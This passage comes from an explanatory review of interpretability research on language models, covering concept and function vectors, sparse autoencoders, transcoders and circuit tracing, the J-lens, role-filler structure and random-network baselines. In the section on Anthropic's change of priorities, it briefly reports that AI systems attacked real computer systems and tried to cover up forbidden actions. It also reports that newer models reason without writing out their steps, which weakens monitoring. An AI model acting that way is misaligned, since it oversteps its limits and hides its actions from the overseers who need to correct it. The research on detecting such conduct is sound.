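| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

"Su" is probably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet", and the multiple-choice answers began with a bracket, so the function vectors carried the format as well as the concept. Across all concepts and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats.

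Function vectors could still have an abstract part. Suppose that each one is the sum of a format vector of length 3 and a concept vector of length 1, all perpendicular to each other. Two function vectors with the same format but different concepts then have a similarity of 9/10, while two with the same concept but different formats have a similarity of 1/10. These numbers are much like the measured ones, even though the concept part is identical in every format and a later layer could easily read it. One of Opiełka and colleagues' own checks supports this possibility. When they patched activations from one format into another, the same function vector heads still had the largest effects. So these heads evidently carry something that works across formats, mixed with a larger signal about the format itself.

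Concept vectors, by contrast, can apparently strengthen a concept that is already present in the prompt but can hardly start a task. In the earlier study by Opiełka and colleagues, adding a function vector to a prompt without examples gave the right answer 50% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 58% in the 70B model. Adding a concept vector gave it 14% and 2% of the time. The two studies' results also differ on multiple choice. In the earlier one, concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect on mixed prompts. The later study searched for the best steering strength and number of heads for each model, which may account for the difference.

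Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads might detect the task while function vector heads carry it out, or that concept heads might be a backup the model rarely needs. In the earlier study, the concept heads often represented the right concept even when the model's answer was wrong, which fits detection but doesn't rule out a backup. Ablating the concept heads and checking whether the function vectors change would be a more direct test.

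The earlier study also found no invariant representation for "previous" and "next". The best head scored 0.16 for these concepts, compared with 0.75 for the verbal ones. Llama 3.1 70B nevertheless got 98% right on items such as "Monday, Tuesday" and 62% right when it had to find the item before or after a marked one in a sequence. It seems to solve these tasks in separate ways. Results on letter-string puzzles also suggest this. In these puzzles, if "abc" becomes "abd", then "ghi" should become "ghj". The model solved 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% when the prompt gave an alphabet in which two letters had changed places, and none when ten had.

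Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that the method could have missed a nonlinear representation. The tasks also differ more than an open question and a multiple-choice one do, because naming the day after Monday requires memory, while finding the letter after an asterisk requires only the prompt. Still, a model with one reusable state for "next" should not depend so heavily on the familiar order of the alphabet.

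## Features found by training a second model, and the computations traced with them

To find a head that represents "antonym" or "next", researchers first have to think of the concept and write prompts for it, so they can't discover features that nobody thought to test. Listing what each neuron or coordinate responds to also has problems, because many neurons are polysemantic and the residual stream has no preferred axes. Many researchers have therefore trained a second network to break a model's activations into parts, then tried to work out what the parts represent.

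### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns from examples. It computes a strength $a_i$ for every entry in the dictionary, then rebuilds the activation $h$ from the entries with a strength above zero:

$$a_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot h+b_i),\qquad \hat h = c+\sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

The vector $e_i$ detects feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training adjusts these vectors, along with the constants $b_i$ and $c$, to minimise a loss over many activations:

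$$L = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without this penalty, an SAE with enough entries could reproduce all the activations perfectly without revealing anything about their structure.

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers. French text gives (3, 0), legal text gives (0, 4), and French legal text gives (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds all three exactly. On French legal text its strengths are 3 and 4, a total of 7. Adding the direction (0.6, 0.8) lowers the total needed to 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). A detector with $e=(5/3,\,5/4)$ and $b=-5$ would give this new entry a strength of 5 + 5 − 5 = 5 on French legal text, and 5 − 5 = 0 on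 text that is only French or only legal.

Training therefore favours a separate feature for French legal text, and the "French" feature can stay off for some French text. The model itself may have only a feature for French and another for legal text. The features an SAE finds thus depend on the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size as well as on the model.

Dictionaries grew quickly. In October 2023, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, published a study of a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The dictionary the researchers examined most closely had about 4,000 features. By May 2024, they had trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the researchers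 amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. This is good evidence of an abstraction in this one case, but a claim about dictionaries in general would also need comparisons with random controls.

Features also differ in how much the model uses them. In preliminary work for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner found that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

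### Transcoders

An SAE describes the network's state at one point but not how the network computed that state. Researchers could train one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output. However, any effect of an input feature on an output feature would pass through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the size of that effect would depend on the rest of the input.

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the whole layer. It reads the layer's input $x$ and learns to reproduce the layer's output with sparse features:

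$$\hat y = c+\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+b_i)\,d_i, \qquad L=\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\hat y\rVert^2+\text{sparsity penalty}$$

A transcoder has the same form as an ordinary MLP layer, with features in place of neurons, but it has far more features than the layer has neurons, and only a few are active at a time. It can therefore replace the layer it imitates. Researchers can measure how strongly one feature directly affects another in a later layer by taking the dot product of the earlier feature's output vector and the later feature's detection vector.

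Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the explanations, because a feature appears only once even if several MLP layers in a row would otherwise pass it along. They trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

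### From features to a computation

To explain one output on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues follow six steps:

1. **Replace the MLP layers.** They run the model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers. With the largest dictionary, the altered 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, which excluded the easiest ones.
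2. **Freeze attention.** For the chosen prompt, they fix every head's attention pattern at the values it had in the original model. They also fix the scaling factors in layer normalisation.
3. **Add error terms.** At each layer and position, they add whatever the transcoder missed, so that all activations and outputs match the original exactly.
4. **Compute the links.** The effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is now $A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ covers every path between the two through the residual stream and the frozen heads, but not through other features.
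5. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can have millions of links. An algorithm keeps the nodes and links with the most influence on the output. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses only 20% of the explained behaviour.
6. **Test the original model.** They strengthen or suppress a feature's direction in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

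For example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, while a "state" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.2. The "Texas" feature receives 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 and becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. Because the contributions add up exactly to the feature's input, researchers can determine how much came from each source.

The error terms guarantee the exact match after the third step, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. The transcoder could also compute the same output differently from the model. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the interventions in the final step. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of these interventions generally agreed with the graphs in direction and rough pattern, with some deviations.

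### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could skip Texas, since "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" must often occur together in its training text.

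The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas features and the capital features promote "Austin". There is also a direct link from the Dallas features to features that promote "Austin". (Each of these is a group of related features that the researchers put together by hand.)

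To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added California features taken from the same question asked about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Adding Georgia features produced "Atlanta", and adding Byzantine Empire features produced "Constantinople", although they had to add the features at greater strength for places outside the United States.

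Nothing in the original prompt is associated with Sacramento, so the shortcut can't explain that answer. The California state also worked in a prompt about a different city from the one it came from, which suggests that it isn't tied to Oakland. For this question, then, the state appears to be both invariant and causal. The Byzantine case is weaker evidence because of the stronger push. (Arora and colleagues later traced the same question through MLP neurons, without a second network.)

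### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Their published examples come from that quarter, so they are evidence that clean multi-step computations exist but not of how common they are.

Freezing attention hides why each head attended where it did. In one example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces each letter to its word, but "National" has hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word matters mainly because it affects where heads attend, which the graph can't show. The error terms have no incoming links, so whatever the transcoder missed remains unexplained. The graph also omits inactive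 features, even if the answer depended on their being inactive.

Attention scores can also be broken down into features. If the activations at the two positions are $h_t\approx\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i$ and $h_s\approx\sum_j\beta_j\phi_j$, then

$$(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_s)\approx\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\,\beta_j\,(W_Q\phi_i)\cdot(W_K\phi_j)$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, such as "speaks" and "Canadian city" in the rule that Friedman and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. In July 2025, Anthropic's team added such terms to its graphs. The drawback is that a single head has some 10,000 terms for every two positions, with about a hundred features active at each position.

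### Reading a state by the words it leads to

In July 2026, Anthropic published an approach that needs no trained dictionary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that a model could put into words. The title comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processors, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace all of them can read.

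Their method, the J-lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. For a single prompt, calculus gives the answer as a table of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

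They then apply the model's final matrix $W_U$ to $J_\ell h_\ell$, after the usual rescaling, to get a score for every token. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, the direction in layer $\ell$ that makes a particular token more likely on average.

The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a state for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "8". Across ordinary texts, the same state would mostly make the word "spider" more likely, so the J-lens shows "spider". The word appears in the middle layers even though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

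To test whether the model uses this state, the researchers swapped it for another. If the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap would change an activation of (5, 1, 7) to (1, 5, 7), leaving the rest unchanged. (Real J-lens vectors are not perpendicular, so the calculation is slightly more complicated.) After "spider" was swapped for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "6", the number of legs on an ant. On 50 two-step questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the predicted answer became the model's top choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

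The "spider" vector might contain a little of the answer "8", in which case swapping animals would also swap answers. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues applied both kinds of swap at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

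The researchers also tested whether any direction correlated with "spider" would have worked equally well. They built a separate vector for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and asked different questions about it. They then split each vector into a J-space component, made of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component usually accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance. The table shows how often swapping each part produced the predicted answer on 90 questions.

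| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the separate vector | 61% |
| Remainder of the separate vector | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part of the activation held at its normal value | 6% |

Most of what distinguishes the concept in the activations has little effect on the answer unless it changes the J-space component in later layers.

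The Dallas experiment didn't show whether several operations use the same intermediate state. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap of "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when their strength was doubled. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They failed mostly where the original concept was weak in the J-lens before the swap. This is evidence that different operations can read the same state, but changing that state often didn't have the predicted effect.

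### When the model doesn't use the state

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". The model then identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But the swap didn't stop it from continuing the passage in fluent Spanish or detecting a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight passages, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in every task.

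The model must therefore hold the information about the language in more than one form. It uses the form the J-lens finds to answer questions, and some other form to continue the text. The same state was causal for some tasks and irrelevant for others, so whether a state counts as an abstraction can depend on the task.

In another experiment, the model read text with lines of a fixed width. It continued the text and broke lines at about the right place without any numbers appearing in the J-lens. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for only the first letter of the number, the same replacement changed its answer from "F" to "S".

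The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Even when the range covered many layers, scores barely fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Translation, summarising and school maths problems also suffered, though the model did much better on the maths problems if it could write out its steps.

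### How much the J-lens covers

About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position in the middle layers. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance of the activations beyond what random directions would explain. Variance is a poor measure of importance, though. MLP layers in the middle of the model amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but amplify the output vectors of single neurons hardly more than random ones. Gurnee and colleagues also identified a set of attention heads, 1% of those in the middle layers, that are especially good at copying J-lens vectors from one position to another. When the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked what it noticed, the model named the concept 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time after they ablated these heads.

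The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its readings in the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack such concepts or store them in a form that the method can't read. They also haven't found what determines which concepts enter the J-space.

Public reviewers disagreed more about how to interpret the experiments than about the experiments themselves. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research", but they also examine how language models differ from the human workspace and propose further experiments. They had discussed the work with Lindsey before publication, and Anthropic changed the paper partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and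 colleagues acknowledge two large differences from the human workspace. They found no clearly separate specialised processors, and information spreads through the layers in a single pass, whereas the theory of the human workspace relies on signals that travel back and forth.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, questioned how new the result was, since Lindsey and colleagues had already traced hidden multi-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The objection is fair for the spider example, which closely resembles the earlier Dallas one. But the comparison between the J-space component and the remainder goes beyond that earlier work, as do the tasks in which a concept is present but has no effect. Neither depends on the proposed resemblance to the human brain.

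### Roles and fillers

A J-lens reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" lists concepts but, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't show how they fit together. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same concepts, so a model that only added up the concepts' vectors could not distinguish the two sentences.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this problem by attaching each element, or filler, to a role such as "subject". Their hypothesis is that an activation has approximately the form

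$$h\approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ the vector for its role. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, giving a matrix. For example, let "cats" be (1, 0), "dogs" (0, 1), "subject" (1, 0) and "object" (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\text{cats chase dogs}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{dogs chase cats}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

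Multiplying either matrix by the "subject" vector gives that sentence's subject, which is (1, 0) for the sentence with cats as subject and (0, 1) for the other. This is the same arithmetic as in the associative memory described earlier, with roles as keys and fillers as values. Unlike an associative memory, which is part of the weights, the matrix here is a temporary state for one sentence. The map $W$ and constant $b$ stretch and rotate the result, so the structure may not be visible in individual coordinates.

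The DISCOVER method starts with a guess about the roles. It then learns the vectors, $W$, and $b$ that best reproduce a network's activations. Finally, the researchers replace the real activation with the formula's output and count how often the rest of the network still produces the entire correct answer.

They first tried it on small networks that copied, reversed or rearranged lists of letters, covering 12 combinations of four network designs and three tasks. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, average accuracy with the formula was above 99% in 11 combinations and 97.3% in the other. A formula that recorded only which letters were present did badly, except for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. Roles based on a letter's neighbours also did worse, even though there were 729 of them and only 21 roles based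 on position, so the formula's success isn't simply due to having more numbers to adjust.

### Roles in language models

McCoy and colleagues next examined seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They looked at the activation at the full stop after a list or sentence, which can contain information about everything before it. To measure how much it contained, they trained separate networks to reconstruct the words from it alone. These networks were always right for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". For more complex sentences they were usually right more than half the time, even though a reconstruction counted as right only if every word was correct.

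The role-and-filler formula worked as well as the real activations for simple sentences and nearly as well for lists. For complex sentences, roles based on word position did much better than roles based on grammar, so the activation at the full stop seems to record mainly word order.

The separate networks often reconstructed complex sentences better from the formula than from the real activations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the models contain a noisy version of the proposed structure and the formula provides a clean one. This is plausible, but the result also shows that reconstructing the words doesn't test whether the formula fully reproduces the activation. The separate networks were not part of the language models, so these results don't establish that the models use the structure.

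McCoy and colleagues addressed this with GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. At every layer, they replaced the model's activations for the words of each problem with those given by the formula, leaving only the activations for the fixed instructions unchanged. This time, the language model itself had to work with the substituted states. Its answers stayed largely the same when the formula used suitable roles, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list called x".

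The formula also predicts how to edit a state. If roles are positions counted from the left, then for the letter lists QMZ, QS, VS and VMZ,

$$h(\text{QMZ})-h(\text{QS})+h(\text{VS})=h(\text{VMZ})$$

because everything but V in first place, M in second and Z in third cancels out. In a sentence experiment, McCoy and colleagues took the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and moved "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's. The network then behaved as if the lawyer had been clever. The formula also worked for new combinations. After learning from sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it could predict the activations for sentences in which it was.

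These new combinations matter most for the question of abstraction. If every pair of word and role had a separate vector, a formula could match the sentences it was fitted to but would have no basis for predicting a new pair. A role that combines predictably with new words is invariant across those words, and the edits suggest that later computation uses it. These roles cover a much wider range of inputs than the symbols in Llama3-70B's ABA puzzles.

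However, the researchers supply the roles, so the method can't discover a structure that nobody has proposed. A formula that fits may also contain more structure than the network does. For example, a formula with positions from both ends would perfectly fit a network that tracked only positions from the left. The researchers' program also assigns each word its role before they apply the formula, so the results don't show how GPT-OSS determines that "clever" describes the doctor.

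### A change of priorities

Circuit tracing and dictionaries were part of a long-term plan at Anthropic to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the interpretability team had moved away from this plan. The team now focuses on research that could help with AI safety within about 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

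One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, while methods that translate internal activity into text are improving. Anthropic already uses such methods to monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Reading a model's written reasoning may also soon reveal less about what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites a similar finding from OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. As models do more of their reasoning internally, developers have a greater need to be able to inspect their activations.

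Researchers also have more misbehaviour to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and finding the cause often requires knowing what a model represented internally when it acted. Researchers may only need to know whether a particular concept was active and whether it affected the decision, which doesn't require a complete explanation of the network.

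Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier, shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Both decisions are evidence that complete explanations are hard to get with current methods, but they have little bearing on whether models form abstractions, because a network could have many clear concepts and still be too large and tangled for anyone to describe in full.

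## Tests against random networks and other baselines

A method for finding concepts can return clear ones even from an untrained network. Text already has structure, since words recur and legal terms tend to appear near other legal terms. The architecture preserves some of this structure because the residual stream carries information about each token through the layers. An SAE's training objective also favors sparse descriptions of activations, so the SAE will produce them whether or not the model uses their components.

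Suppose researchers sample 100 features from an SAE and find a clear meaning for 80 of them. They repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights and find a clear meaning for 78. The 80 is hardly evidence of learning, because the method scores almost as high on a model that has learned nothing. Now suppose another method finds a clear meaning for only 30 features in the trained model, but just 2 in the random copy. This is much better evidence, despite the lower score, because the margin over the random copy is 28 features instead of 2.

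But a small margin doesn't prove that the two sets of features are alike. The 80 might be concepts such as sarcasm and the 78 single words, and a clarity score wouldn't show the difference.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model.

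| Version | What remains from training |
|---|---|
| Trained model | Everything |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | The embeddings, the final matrix, and the mean and variance of every other weight matrix |
| Random weights throughout | Only the mean and variance of each matrix |
| Starting weights | Nothing |
| Noise control | All weights except the embeddings, which fresh random numbers replace at every occurrence of a token |

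Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each sampled feature, based on passages that activated it. The same model was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For Pythia 6.9B, the scores of the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control's scores stayed near 0.5. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations.

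The versions did differ in how many different tokens activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise with depth.

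One feature found in Pythia 6.9B before training responded to the word "trainers" in passages about coaches, sports shoes and medical simulators. Its automatic description began "Nouns denoting people who train others", so a feature that detected one word appeared to represent a concept. In the random networks, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description fitted. Only the trained network had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

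Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned computations. They explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. Their result also provides little evidence about any single feature. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the bridge's name in several languages and to pictures of it. A random network wouldn't be expected to give similar activations to all of these, so a good average score for random networks isn't evidence against that feature.

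### Why a random network has structure to find

A random network gives each word an arbitrary embedding, but it's the same one every time. In the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia 6.9B's residual stream, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. A detector that points along the vector for "trainers" therefore responds strongly to that word and barely to others.

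Random layers need not destroy this structure. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The same features are active at the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. An SAE can search for the new directions as it would have for the old ones. But in the noise control, "trainers" gets a different vector each time, so no single direction can represent it.

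Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random MLP networks. SAEs could describe the outputs more sparsely than the inputs, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise with no features. Random networks may therefore create apparent features as well as preserve those in the text. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

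### Different dictionaries from the same model

Chance in an SAE's training also affects which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its detection vector and output direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

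The two dictionaries for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. The two for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. One responded to the abbreviated country name in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses features that people would find meaningful. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which is evidence against the idea that a large enough dictionary would find every feature. Paulo and Belrose recommend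 treating a dictionary as "a pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than as the features the model actually uses.

How much the dictionaries disagree depends on the type of SAE. Dictionaries from SAEs trained with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, as described in the last section, agreed more than dictionaries from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each input and set the rest to zero.

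Two SAEs can also learn different dictionaries that are both valid. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a position on a circle. One SAE might describe the circle with directions that point at Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and the other with directions that fall between the days. The two dictionaries would share no directions, but both would span the same plane.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2's residual stream. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features rarely matched one by one, but the subspace they spanned in one SAE was a good approximation to the subspace they spanned in another.

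The effect also appeared in artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in almost every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Features that share a plane can therefore be unstable, but the experiment doesn't show that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

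Removing the stable features from the SAE's reconstruction also harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. These results don't overturn the 30% for Llama, because the dictionaries were an eighth the size, the model was much smaller, and the matching rule compared only output directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues then trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, so stability separates trained from random networks. Description scores do not, because the automatic descriptions could still score highly on the random network. The collapse is a little surprising if SAEs on random networks mostly find single tokens, since the tokens are the same for every seed. One possible reason is that a dictionary of 16,384 features can't cover all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000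 tokens, so different runs could learn different ones.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions. The most common features were active in one sample in 16, and the rarest in one in 300,000. They trained four SAE designs, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

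All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the activation variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. In this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing nearly all the rare features.

When every feature was equally common, the same three designs recovered almost nothing, though they still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible.

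The test may be harder than real activations in one respect, because it has fewer dimensions and so more interference. By the interference formula given earlier, reading one feature when 20 others are active produces a typical error of $\sqrt{20/100}\approx 0.45$ in 100 dimensions. The error would be 0.09 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. However, real features are correlated, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder.

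Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. One froze the output directions at random values, another froze the detection vectors at random values, and the third let the output directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. The table gives results for one SAE design in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The last row gives the score expected from a method with no information or an edit that changes nothing.

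| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Output directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Output directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Detection vectors frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| No information or no edit | 0 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

The editing test replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others unchanged, so making no edit earns about half the maximum.

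Across all the models and layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. Their summary that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong, because it takes the best baseline for each measure.

The baseline that did best at editing is also not very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that start, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. In 2,304 dimensions, a similarity of 0.6 is almost 30 times the typical overlap between random vectors, so there is plenty of room to learn. When the output directions were truly frozen, the margin over doing nothing fell from 0.22 to 0.05.

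On concept detection, however, the SAE with frozen output directions kept 0.19 of the 0.22 margin. The test picks the best of about 74,000 features for each concept, and with that many features, some will fit by luck. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses. Scores for automatic descriptions are also weak evidence, because the SAE whose output directions stayed near their random start scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

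Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE, whereas Heap and colleagues randomised the model. The activations in the Gemma experiments still came from a trained network, so high baseline scores don't suggest that Gemma lacks concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They didn't test transcoders, which the circuit-tracing work relies on.

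### Control tasks for probes

A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs may be using grammatical information in the activations. Alternatively, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, the probe may have learned by itself that "walk" is usually a verb. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label control mentioned earlier to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The control gives every word in the vocabulary one fixed random label, so "walk" might always count as a preposition. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

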